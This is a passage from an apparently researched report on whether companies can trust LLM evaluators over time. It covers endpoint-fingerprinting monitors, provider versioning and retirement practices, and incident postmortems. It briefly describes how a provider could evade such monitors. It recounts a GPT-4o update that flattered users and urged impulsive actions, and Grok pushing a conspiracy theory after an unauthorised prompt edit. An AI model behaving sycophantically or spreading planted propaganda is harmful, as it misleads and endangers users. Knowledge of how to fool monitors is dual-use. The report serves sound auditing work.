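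This study also has public confirmation, which the 37 suspected changes lack. According to Together AI's changelog, the host redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on 29 January 2026. Together AI published the date and both names, so the update was not silent, but a company that didn't read the changelog would have had to discover it by testing.

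*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the replies into numerical vectors and compares the result with a baseline. It adds up the evidence over successive checks, so a weak but persistent difference eventually triggers an alarm. In trials on self-hosted models, the monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and compressed weights at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

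Leshin and colleagues also monitored several hosts of the open model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct in November 2025. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, was stable throughout. Nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint set off an alarm. In December, after an alarm at a third host, Parasail, its staff confirmed that they had switched hardware suppliers because a machine had failed.

Text-only tests also work on current closed models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Each model favours certain options, so the frequencies of its choices work as a fingerprint. The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in all 240 combinations of an advertised model and a substitute. Audits using five questions and 250 requests achieved high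 detection rates and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents each. These were swaps between different models, so the results don't show whether the test would detect a minor update to one model.

Miao and colleagues designed the test to catch resellers who charge for one model and serve another. A changed system prompt or setting can also set off the test, and the test can't identify the cause. That is a drawback for catching resellers, but the company would want to know about such changes anyway.

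### Access, obstruction and evasion

Chauvin and colleagues requested log probabilities from 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, and only 164 (23%) returned them. Access to log probabilities from the leading closed models is getting worse. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned up to 20 per token, whereas GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return 5. Google offered them with Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew them from version 3.0 Pro onwards. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, so a company that uses Claude as an evaluator has to use a text-only test.

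Providers can also make cheap tests more expensive without meaning to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for calls to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. Hidden reasoning causes a similar problem for border inputs, which depend on the first token the model produces. The researchers could not use the method on two Amazon endpoints because the API concealed the reasoning that came first.

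A dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model, or store old log probabilities and return those. Chauvin and colleagues argue that storing enough log probabilities would take too much memory and that discovery would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That is probably right for large providers, but an obscure reseller has less reputation to lose. An hourly request containing only the letter "x" is also very easy to recognise, so the company could make its tests harder to spot by using prompts that look like its normal requests.

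### What an alarm means for the verdicts

Every method described here detects changes in a model's replies to certain prompts, but the company wants to know whether its evaluator's verdicts have changed. The replies can change without the verdicts changing, and vice versa. In one of the 37 suspected changes, an endpoint at Chutes returned different tokens with the same probabilities, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. Parasail's new hardware may not have changed any harmful-or-harmless verdicts.

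Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in the difference between how well the endpoints solved programming problems. A large distance is therefore a good reason to retest an evaluator, but it doesn't measure how much worse the evaluator has become.

The opposite case, in which the monitor misses a change that matters, is more dangerous. The prompt "x" is unlikely to trigger a safety filter, so if the provider tightened its filter for weapons content, the log probabilities would stay the same while the evaluator stopped returning verdicts on weapons. If the provider routes easy and difficult requests to different models, "x" may never reach the model that judges the chatbot's answers. A provider that moved traffic to a new version over several weeks might also avoid a large jump from one day to the next, and the high threshold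 in the field study would miss the change. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to resellers, points out that a pass does not certify that the service is faithful, because the test covers only the samples in it.

Li suggests a more direct check, an "anchor set" of items and human labels that never change. If a company's dashboard shows more harmful answers than last month, either the chatbot has become worse or the judge has become stricter. Changes in the chatbot can't affect the judge's scores on the anchor set, so a shift in those scores suggests that the judge has changed.

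The company can use its 3,000 harmful answers as anchors. By the formula for clean records, if the evaluator misses 1% of harmful answers after a change, sending it 300 of them would show at least one miss with 95% probability. Sending the same 300 every day would add little for rare types of harm. If the set contains no coded threats, for example, it cannot show that the evaluator has stopped recognising such threats.

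A monitor is useful even when it raises no alarm. Suppose the company believes there was a 35% chance of a change during the six months in which it built up its record, and that its monitor would catch 90% of changes. If no alarm went off, the chance of an unnoticed change falls to about 5%. The 90% is an assumption, and the company shouldn't take it from the accuracy score of 0.915, which is not a detection rate and comes from small models in a laboratory. If the monitor would catch only half of the changes that matter, the chance of an unnoticed one is still about 21%.

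## What providers document about versions, aliases and retirement

When a monitor raises an alarm, the company will want to know what changed and when. Usually only the provider knows, so the company has to rely on the provider's changelogs, model lists and retirement notices. These documents are also its best guide to how long it can use a snapshot, which limits how long a track record it can build for that snapshot.

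### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall surveyed what nine model providers and seven hosts publish about their models. The providers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The hosts were AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations, and four more that apply only to hosts. One person did all the scoring and linked each score to a passage in the documentation or an API response. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. No second person scored the providers independently, so it is unclear how often two raters would disagree.

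| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
| --- | --- |
| Offers identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
| Maintains a public changelog | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents an identifier that users can pin | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated for safety | 1, in part |
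| Lets outsiders confirm that the served system is the one it evaluated | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a particular version | 0 |

The paper gives two different figures for how many providers document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, four in one place and three in another. Both are well below the eight that keep a changelog. Most changelogs cover launches and prices, but the company mainly needs to know about changes in behaviour.

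Providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. These totals are less useful than the individual counts, because a provider can earn points for a machine-readable changelog or a setting that reduces random variation without helping anyone find out which model produced a verdict.

The scorecard also measures only what providers publish, so a score doesn't show whether a provider changes its models secretly or serves the model it names. Fireworks AI had the most suspected changes per endpoint in the hourly monitoring and also the lowest score among the hosts, but only by one point out of four.

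GPT-5 is a good example of thorough documentation that still leaves a gap. OpenAI published a 40-page safety report with results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but the report does not link either name to a dated snapshot. A company that pinned gpt-5-2025-08-07 therefore can't tell which of the published results, if any, describe its evaluator. (The results concern the model's own answers rather than its judgements of other models' answers, so they would be of limited use anyway.)

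Anthropic came closest to closing this gap. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, though some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots. The model name in an API response is still only the provider's statement about what it ran. The company should record that name with every verdict but can't treat it as proof.

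### The models behind deepseek-chat

Abraham and Bucknall's clearest example of a changing alias is deepseek-chat. The table uses the dates in DeepSeek's *Change Log* to show what would have happened to the company's record if it had used this alias from 17 May 2024 to 1 December 2025 and spread its 3,000 clean checks evenly over that period.

| Date of release | New model behind deepseek-chat | Days until the next release | Checks | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
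| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | 42 | 224 | 1.3% |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | 69 | 368 | 0.8% |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | 96 | 512 | 0.6% |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | 16 | 85 | 3.5% |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | 88 | 469 | 0.6% |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | 150 | 799 | 0.4% |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | 32 | 170 | 1.7% |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | 7 | 37 | 7.8% |
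| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 63 | 336 | 0.9% |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | – | 0 | None |

No single version would have had enough checks to support the company's 0.1% bound, and the version that arrived on the last day would have had none.

Some of these releases were probably minor for an evaluator, such as V3.1-Terminus, which reduced the mixing of Chinese and English. The release of 17 May 2024 looks more important. It made the model follow its system prompt better, and in DeepSeek's tests it raised the share of replies in valid JSON (a format that other software can read) from 78% to 85%. Many evaluators keep their grading instructions in the system prompt and return verdicts in JSON, so this release could have changed both the verdicts and how many of them the company's software could read.

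None of these updates was silent by the stricter definition, because DeepSeek published a version and date for each. A company that had dated its verdicts could have sorted them by version afterwards. But the changelog gives no identifiers for requesting the older releases, so the company could not have kept using the version its reviewers had checked.

In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the alias to an eleventh model, V4-Flash, and announced that the name would be discontinued on 24 July.

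### Versioned names that lead to other models

DeepSeek has also changed the model behind deepseek-v4-flash, the more specific-looking name that replaced deepseek-chat. On 31 July 2026, it moved the name to a version with the same architecture and new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. DeepSeek retired that version in September and now temporarily routes the name to V4.1 Flash. It also changed the model behind its newest name, deepseek-flash, 37 days after introducing it.

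Hosts sometimes redirect requests to a newer model even when the requested name contains a version number. SiliconFlow announced in its *Release notes* that from 11 June 2026 it would automatically send requests for GLM-5 to GLM-5.1. Groq also redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer ones, according to Abraham and Bucknall.

Together AI's *Deprecations* sets out unusually detailed rules for such redirects. If a release is an "upgrade", Together AI redirects the existing endpoint to it after three days' notice, which a company that reads the page once a week could miss. If it is a "new model", customers have to switch themselves. Upgrades have to behave much like the old version, but they may include bug fixes and safety tuning, and safety tuning could easily change what an evaluator classifies as harmful.

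Together AI's redirects also suggest that it interprets "upgrade" broadly. It lists the switch from Mistral-7B to Ministral-3-14B, mentioned earlier, as "same lineage, upgraded version", although the second model has about twice as many parameters. Most people who had validated the first model as a judge would surely consider the second a different judge.

Anthropic's aliases are easier to trace. According to its October 2025 documentation, Anthropic typically moved an alias to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release, so a company could not tell from the release date alone which snapshot produced a verdict that week. However, Anthropic's *Get a Model* describes an API call that returns the model identifier behind an alias. A company that made this call regularly could date each switch quite closely.

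### Content-hashed versions

Replicate, which hosts models published by many developers, identifies each version by a content hash, a string of characters calculated from the version's files. Changing even one number in the files produces a different string. Abraham and Bucknall consider content hashes the strongest form of version identifier in their sample.

Replicate's *Model versions* explains that developers publish a new version when they retrain a model, fix a bug in its code or update other software it depends on. A new version can therefore reflect a change in the surrounding code as well as the weights, which is useful to the company because both can affect verdicts. Older versions remain available, so the company could record the version's 64-character hash when its reviewers check the evaluator and request the same hash a year later.

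The system has two limitations. The examples in Replicate's *Support predictions.create with model, version, or deployment parameters* show that customers can call a model by its name instead of its hash. Replicate also promises to keep the "official models" it maintains up to date with the latest version, so a company that calls one of these by name is using an alias.

A hash also can't prove what ran on the host's computers. Customers still have to trust Replicate to load the files that match the hash, and the hash doesn't cover the processors that run them. But a company that keeps the hash would have a much more precise record than a name like deepseek-chat provides, and Replicate would have to act deliberately to mislead it.

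### Differences between hosts

The same model can have different filters, numerical precision and retirement dates on different hosts. Azure's default content filter is one example. Since November 2026, DeepSeek has offered a similar filter that developers can choose to turn on. It reviews inputs and outputs and returns a refusal marker if it finds a risk. An evaluator that has to read harmful text probably works better with this filter off.

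Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts that disclosed the numerical precision of individual models, and it still does so when it announces new ones. When it added MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, for instance, it said that it serves the model in NVFP4, a compressed four-bit format. Abraham and Bucknall reasonably conclude that other hosts could disclose precision too.

In 2025, Anthropic told developers that snapshots with the same date were identical on all platforms and did not change. Anthropic still promises fixed weights and configuration in its current documentation, but now adds the warning about routers, classifiers and sampling logic. The older wording could have led a company to assume that its record with a snapshot would carry over fully from one host to another.

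A model's retirement date can differ by months between platforms. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired command-r-03-2024 in September 2025, and Bedrock kept it for another 11 months. A company could use this gap to keep its evaluator running, though it would have to check that the model behaved the same way on Bedrock.

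Other services drop some models before the developers do. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that it would remove Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its coding assistant, Copilot, on 1 September, three months before its removal from Anthropic's own API. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* gives 30 November 2026 as the end date for Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, all of which Anthropic plans to keep until at least June 2027. The retirement date that applies to a company is therefore the one set by the service it uses.

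Providers also retire models designed for safety evaluation. Between March 2025 and August 2026, Together AI removed five versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of models for classifying harmful content, from its shared service. None of them is available on the dedicated endpoints that customers can start on demand, but their weights are public, so a company could still run them on its own machines.

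### Contract terms that limit outside testing

If documents can't show which model a provider serves, independent tests become more important, but many contracts discourage them. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, or could plausibly use their terms to do so. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products. Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 had no such restriction. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

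The figure of six depends on a strict reading, since a clause about competing products may never be applied to a safety test. However, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns.

A company that tests its evaluator on its own chatbot's answers is probably using the service in an ordinary way, but it should read the terms more carefully if its chatbot competes with the provider's. Independent researchers who publish comparisons face a greater risk, and the company depends on them for evidence about how often endpoints change. Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers for disclosure and also recommend legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research.

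### How long a pinned record can grow

A provider that never alters a snapshot will still eventually retire it. The table gives the dates for several models that a company might use as evaluators, taken from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later version of the OpenAI page. The last column assumes ten clean checks a day from the snapshot's date until its retirement.

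| Model | Snapshot date | Notice | Retirement | Longest possible record | 95% upper bound at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 891 days | 0.03% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 640 days | 0.05% |
| o4-mini | 16 Apr 2025 | 22 Apr 2026 | 23 Oct 2026 | 555 days | 0.05% |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 491 days | 0.06% |
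| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 Nov 2025 | 23 Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 | 447 days | 0.07% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 427 days | 0.07% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2025 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 Jun 2026 | 397 days | 0.08% |

These are upper limits, because a provider may release a snapshot after its date and companies rarely adopt a model on its first day. If the company had started using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1 January 2026, it would have reached 3,000 checks in late October. By then Anthropic had given notice of the model's retirement, and the company could have relied on its full record for only about a month.

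A tighter bound would require much faster checking. To support a miss rate of at most one in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean checks. That means 70 a day for the whole life of Sonnet 4.5, because checking can't continue once the model is retired.

Companies get some warning of how long a model will last. For most of its active models, Anthropic gives a date before which it does not expect to retire them, generally a year after release. In an early 2026 edition of *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gave 29 September 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it sent the retirement notice one day after that date. The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on 15 October, so a company that adopted the model in early December, when it was still active, could count on only 60 days of use.

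### What a company can do during the notice period

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Hosts often give less. Databricks' *AI models maintenance policy* gives 30 or 90 days' notice, and Together AI normally gives two or three weeks. The next table shows how much new evidence the company could collect about a replacement at ten clean checks a day, if the replacement is available when the notice begins.

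| Notice | Length | New checks | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Together AI, redirect to an upgrade | 3 days | 30 | 9.5% |
| Together AI, shortest normal notice | 2 weeks | 140 | 2.1% |
| Databricks, shorter period | 30 days | 300 | 1.0% |
| Anthropic, minimum | 60 days | 600 | 0.5% |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 92 days | 920 | 0.3% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 183 days | 1,830 | 0.2% |

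The company can supplement these checks with its old labelled answers. Until the provider retires the old model, the company can also compare the two models on new labelled answers.

OpenAI gave three months' notice before retiring GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the retirement notice mentions neither. A company relying on the six-month minimum would have had half the time it had planned for revalidation.

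The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. A reply in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists gpt-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5. By August OpenAI recommended gpt-5.6-sol, and by November gpt-6.1-sol. A company using GPT-5 doesn't have to follow each new recommendation, and it would probably do better to finish testing one suitable model than to restart testing each time the recommendation changes.

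Moving to a replacement model may also force the company to change its settings. Anthropic recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Sonnet 4.5, but models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject any temperature other than the default, and the October 2026 version of Anthropic's API rejects the parameter entirely. If the company ran its old evaluator at temperature 0 to keep verdicts consistent, switching changes both the model and the temperature. The company could separate the two effects by running Sonnet 4.5 at the default temperature before that model retires.

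### Errors and later edits

Providers' documents sometimes contain mistakes. In August 2026, OpenAI's page listed two shutdown dates for gpt-4-1106-preview, one in March and one in October. Together AI still lists an active redirect to DeepSeek-V3.1, but the same page lists that model as removed from its shared service in May. DeepSeek's changelog introduces deepseek-reasoner as the name for its new R1 model, but the next sentence describes it as the name for calling V3.

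Providers also edit old notices. Anthropic's entry for August 2025 now recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement for Sonnet 3.5, although Sonnet 5.5 came out more than a year later. The update helps readers who need a current replacement, but it makes the page an unreliable record of what Anthropic recommended at the time. A company that cites such a page in its safety case should save a dated copy.

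A saved copy proves only what the provider promised or disclosed on that date. To show later that a pinned model stayed the same, the company also needs its own test results from the period.

### Fine-tuned evaluators

Some companies fine-tune a model on their own labelled examples to make it a better evaluator. OpenAI retires a fine-tuned model when it retires the base model. A company that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would lose its evaluator on 14 January 2027, however well it was performing.

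The company would find it difficult to fine-tune a successor at OpenAI, which is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs. The recommended replacement, gpt-6-luna, has not been trained on the company's examples. The company would have to put its grading rules into a prompt or fine-tune a model elsewhere, and either way it would have a different evaluator.

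The original TruthfulQA judges became unavailable when OpenAI shut down their base model, Curie, on 4 January 2024, six months after announcing its retirement.

### Preserved weights and continued access

Anthropic retires models mainly because keeping each one available takes money and computing capacity. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) acknowledges that retiring them has disadvantages even when newer models are clearly better. Häggström's *On model weight preservation* quotes the company's promise to preserve the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models in significant internal use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, considers this more than other AI labs have done.

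Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that it was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, which includes interviewing the model about its retirement. An interview can't replace an evaluator's test results, but preserved weights could be valuable. If a harmful answer caused an accident two years after an evaluator had passed the model, Anthropic could in principle rerun the old model on the same prompt. It would also need the filters and serving software from that time to reproduce the original conditions.

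Preserving a retired model does not give outsiders access to it. Anthropic lists the loss of models for ongoing and comparative research as a downside of retirement. It hopes to make past models publicly available again but has not set a date. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, and directs them to its sales team. Together AI offers many retired models on dedicated endpoints, which customers pay for by the minute or month. A company that wants to keep an old evaluator for comparison should arrange access before the retirement date and budget for it.

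## Incidents in which a service changed while its model name did not

A company's evaluator could behave differently even if the company has permanent access to its weights, because the provider can change the instructions it receives and the machines it runs on. Chauvin and colleagues detected 37 suspected changes from outside but couldn't determine the causes. Sometimes a provider publishes a postmortem, its own analysis of an incident. Because the provider's staff can inspect the whole system, a postmortem is good evidence that a cause is real and of how it works. But it is poor evidence of how common the cause is, because providers tend to write postmortems after many users complain, and few users would notice if a model became worse at recognising one rare type of harm.

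Many of these incidents affected a chat or coding product but not the API, so a company that called the same model through the API may have noticed nothing.

### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that was sycophantic, or too ready to agree with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback and decided by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

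Within a week, users of "GPT-4o" could have been given the old model, the new model, or the new model with a different system prompt. OpenAI had released five major updates under that name since May 2024.

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its models, scoring responses on several signals and adjusting the model to produce higher-scoring ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they caused the sycophancy by weakening the main signal, which had been limiting it.

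Before the launch, tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision. The incident weakens the argument that a new version is no worse because its developer tested it, since OpenAI had more data than any customer could collect and still did not measure the behaviour that went wrong.

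OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes contained too little information. It published the detailed account on 2 May.

That account covers only ChatGPT. A company that pinned a dated GPT-4o snapshot in the API should have avoided this update, but one that used an alias following the ChatGPT model could have received it. Reviewers who pasted answers into ChatGPT could not pin a snapshot.

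A sycophantic evaluator would be most likely to err when the request reveals which verdict someone wants. If a reviewer asked it to "confirm that this reply is safe", or disputed a verdict of "harmful", it might give in too easily. It might also excuse a chatbot that encouraged an angry user, because it had learned to write such replies itself. OpenAI published no tests of the model as a judge, so the size of these effects is unknown.

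The company's record would probably not have settled the matter. At ten checks a day, it would have had about 60 checks from 24 to 29 April, and even if none had found a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate for those days would be 4.9%. Resending old labelled answers might not have helped either, because a neutrally worded request doesn't show which answer would please the user.

### Grok's altered system prompts

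On 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt that xAI's chatbot Grok used for replying to posts on X, so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

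Users noticed at once, and xAI explained the incident on Thursday night, according to Gizmodo. The company said the change was unauthorised and was made at about 3:15 a.m. PST. California is on daylight time in May, so xAI may have meant PDT, which would put the change an hour earlier. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to introduce stricter checks, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

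This was one of the three Grok incidents that Chauvin and colleagues count in 2025. In February, Grok briefly censored certain sources, which xAI also blamed on an unauthorised change. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI reversed changes to the prompt after Grok gave racist responses. Grok also questioned the death toll of the Holocaust around the time of the May incident, and The Decoder found that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible. Outsiders may not know which answers a change affected, even when the provider gives the time of the change to the minute.

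xAI's May statement refers to the prompt of the "response bot" on X. Developers who use a model through an API normally write their own system prompt, so an evaluator built that way was probably unaffected. If somebody had made the same edit to instructions that xAI added to API requests, version pinning would not have helped.

The May edit would have been fairly easy to spot in a model used as an evaluator. Replies about South Africa contain no verdict on the answer being evaluated, so the company's software would have logged a burst of unreadable results, unless it treated them as "no harm found". The human-checked record would have been less useful. At ten checks a day, only one or two would fall within a four-hour fault, and a single daily test would have a one-in-six chance of running during it.

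An edit like February's would be harder to notice. An evaluator that ignores certain sources still returns verdicts in the right format, and only the verdicts that depend on those sources change. A company that checks political misinformation could get unreliable verdicts on that subject while its verdicts on weapons or self-harm stay the same.

The prompts that xAI publishes on GitHub could help a company work out afterwards when the instructions changed, but the company would still have to trust that xAI runs those prompts.

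### Claude's infrastructure faults

Between early August and mid-September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse, although nobody had intended to change the models. At first, users' complaints looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The details in the table come from Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Sam McAllister, 2025).

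| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed or reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The router sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| A wrong setting on Google's TPU chips produced stray Thai or Chinese characters and errors in code | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token | 25 August | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus |

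The routing fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it balanced traffic between servers, and two days later the share of affected requests peaked at 16%. The peak was 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Two companies using the same pinned snapshot could therefore have had very different shares of their requests affected, depending on which endpoint they used.

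The compiler bug could have been particularly harmful to an evaluator. The model calculated probabilities at 16-bit precision, but the compiler converted some operations to 32-bit, so different steps could disagree about which token was most probable. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for tokens that went missing at temperature 0. Its engineers removed the workaround when they rewrote the code in August, because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

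Suppose an evaluator gives "harmful" a probability of 90% and "harmless" 8%. If the bug drops "harmful", "harmless" becomes the most probable token, and at temperature 0 the model returns it. Anthropic found that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which is one reason the company's tests didn't detect the problem. An evaluator that writes out its reasoning might also recover, but one that returns a single word can't. Whether the bug appeared also depended on factors such as the number of requests in a batch, so the same request could fail once and succeed the next time.

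Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed contradictory. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident page on its status site, says detailed user reports helped isolate the bugs and lists the API among the affected services, alongside the chat and coding products. Anthropic confirmed two of the faults on that page on 9 September and published the postmortem on 17 September.

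Version pinning would not have protected a company that used Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API, and the company might not have noticed the fault from its own record of checks. If it had run ten checks a day from 5 August to 4 September, and misrouting had stayed at its peak rate throughout the final week, about 13 of its 310 checks would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if the evaluator missed one in ten harmful answers on those servers, the company would have had about a 25% chance of seeing no misses.

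The misrouting was also "sticky": follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. Misses could therefore have come in clusters, which makes a clean record weaker evidence. A reviewer who doubted an answer and repeated the request in the same conversation might well have reached the same server and taken the matching answer as confirmation.

A monitor that sampled one response an hour could easily have missed the misrouting early on. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, a day's 24 responses include no misrouted ones about 82% of the time. Anthropic's remedy was to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems.

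### Claude Code in spring 2026

The most instructive account from 2026 concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users complained for weeks that it had become worse. *Mystery solved* (2026) mentions an audit by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, that covered 6,852 session files and over 234,000 tool calls. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes:

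- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long delays could make the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
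- On 16 April it added a length limit to the system prompt, including 25 words between tool calls. It removed the limit on 20 April.

The incident affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit developers use to build their own agents, but not the API. It could therefore have affected an evaluator that reads files and runs tools before giving a verdict. It would not have affected an evaluator that sent single requests to the API under the same model name.

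Lower effort would matter most for cases that need long reasoning, such as a harmful plan spread over many messages. The caching bug would affect an evaluator that resumed work after a reviewer's lunch break but not one that ran without interruption. Pinning the model would not have prevented either problem, but setting the effort explicitly would have avoided the drop in effort. Of the three changes, the lower effort was the only one that Anthropic explained to users at the time, in a message within the product.

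Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks and found no loss. It later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A customer would have difficulty detecting a drop of that size. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%, a customer would need roughly 1,800 labelled cases from before the change and another 1,800 from after it, unless they tested both versions on the same cases. A customer running ten checks a day would have had about 40 from the period when the limit applied.

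The caching bug also passed human and automated code review before reaching users. Anthropic later gave the faulty code, with the surrounding code for context, to two of its models. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is only one case, but it shows that two versions of an AI reviewer can disagree about a real defect.

### The delay before customers learn of a fault

A company goes on relying on an evaluator's verdicts until somebody tells it about a fault or its own tests find one. In these incidents, the provider's detailed explanation came between one and 50 days after the change:

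| Change | Began | Ended | Detailed explanation | Days from start to explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 2 May | 8 |
| Grok's prompt | 14 May 2025 | Within hours | 15 May | 1 |
| Claude routing fault | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 17 September | 43 |
| Claude Code, lower effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 23 April | 50 |
| Claude Code, caching bug | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 23 April | 28 |
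| Claude Code, length limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 23 April | 7 |

The most conspicuous fault was explained soonest. By the time Anthropic explained the routing fault, a company using an affected model to evaluate chatbot releases could have approved several. The explanation would still have been useful because it gave the affected dates and models. The company could have re-evaluated the answers from that period if it had kept them as well as the verdicts.

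### Requests that go to a different model

A provider can also send some requests to a different model based on their content. In February 2026, a user of OpenAI's coding tool Codex posted a log in *Ask HN* (2026) after noticing that GPT-5.3-Codex had become slower and felt different. The log listed gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 as the model that had responded.

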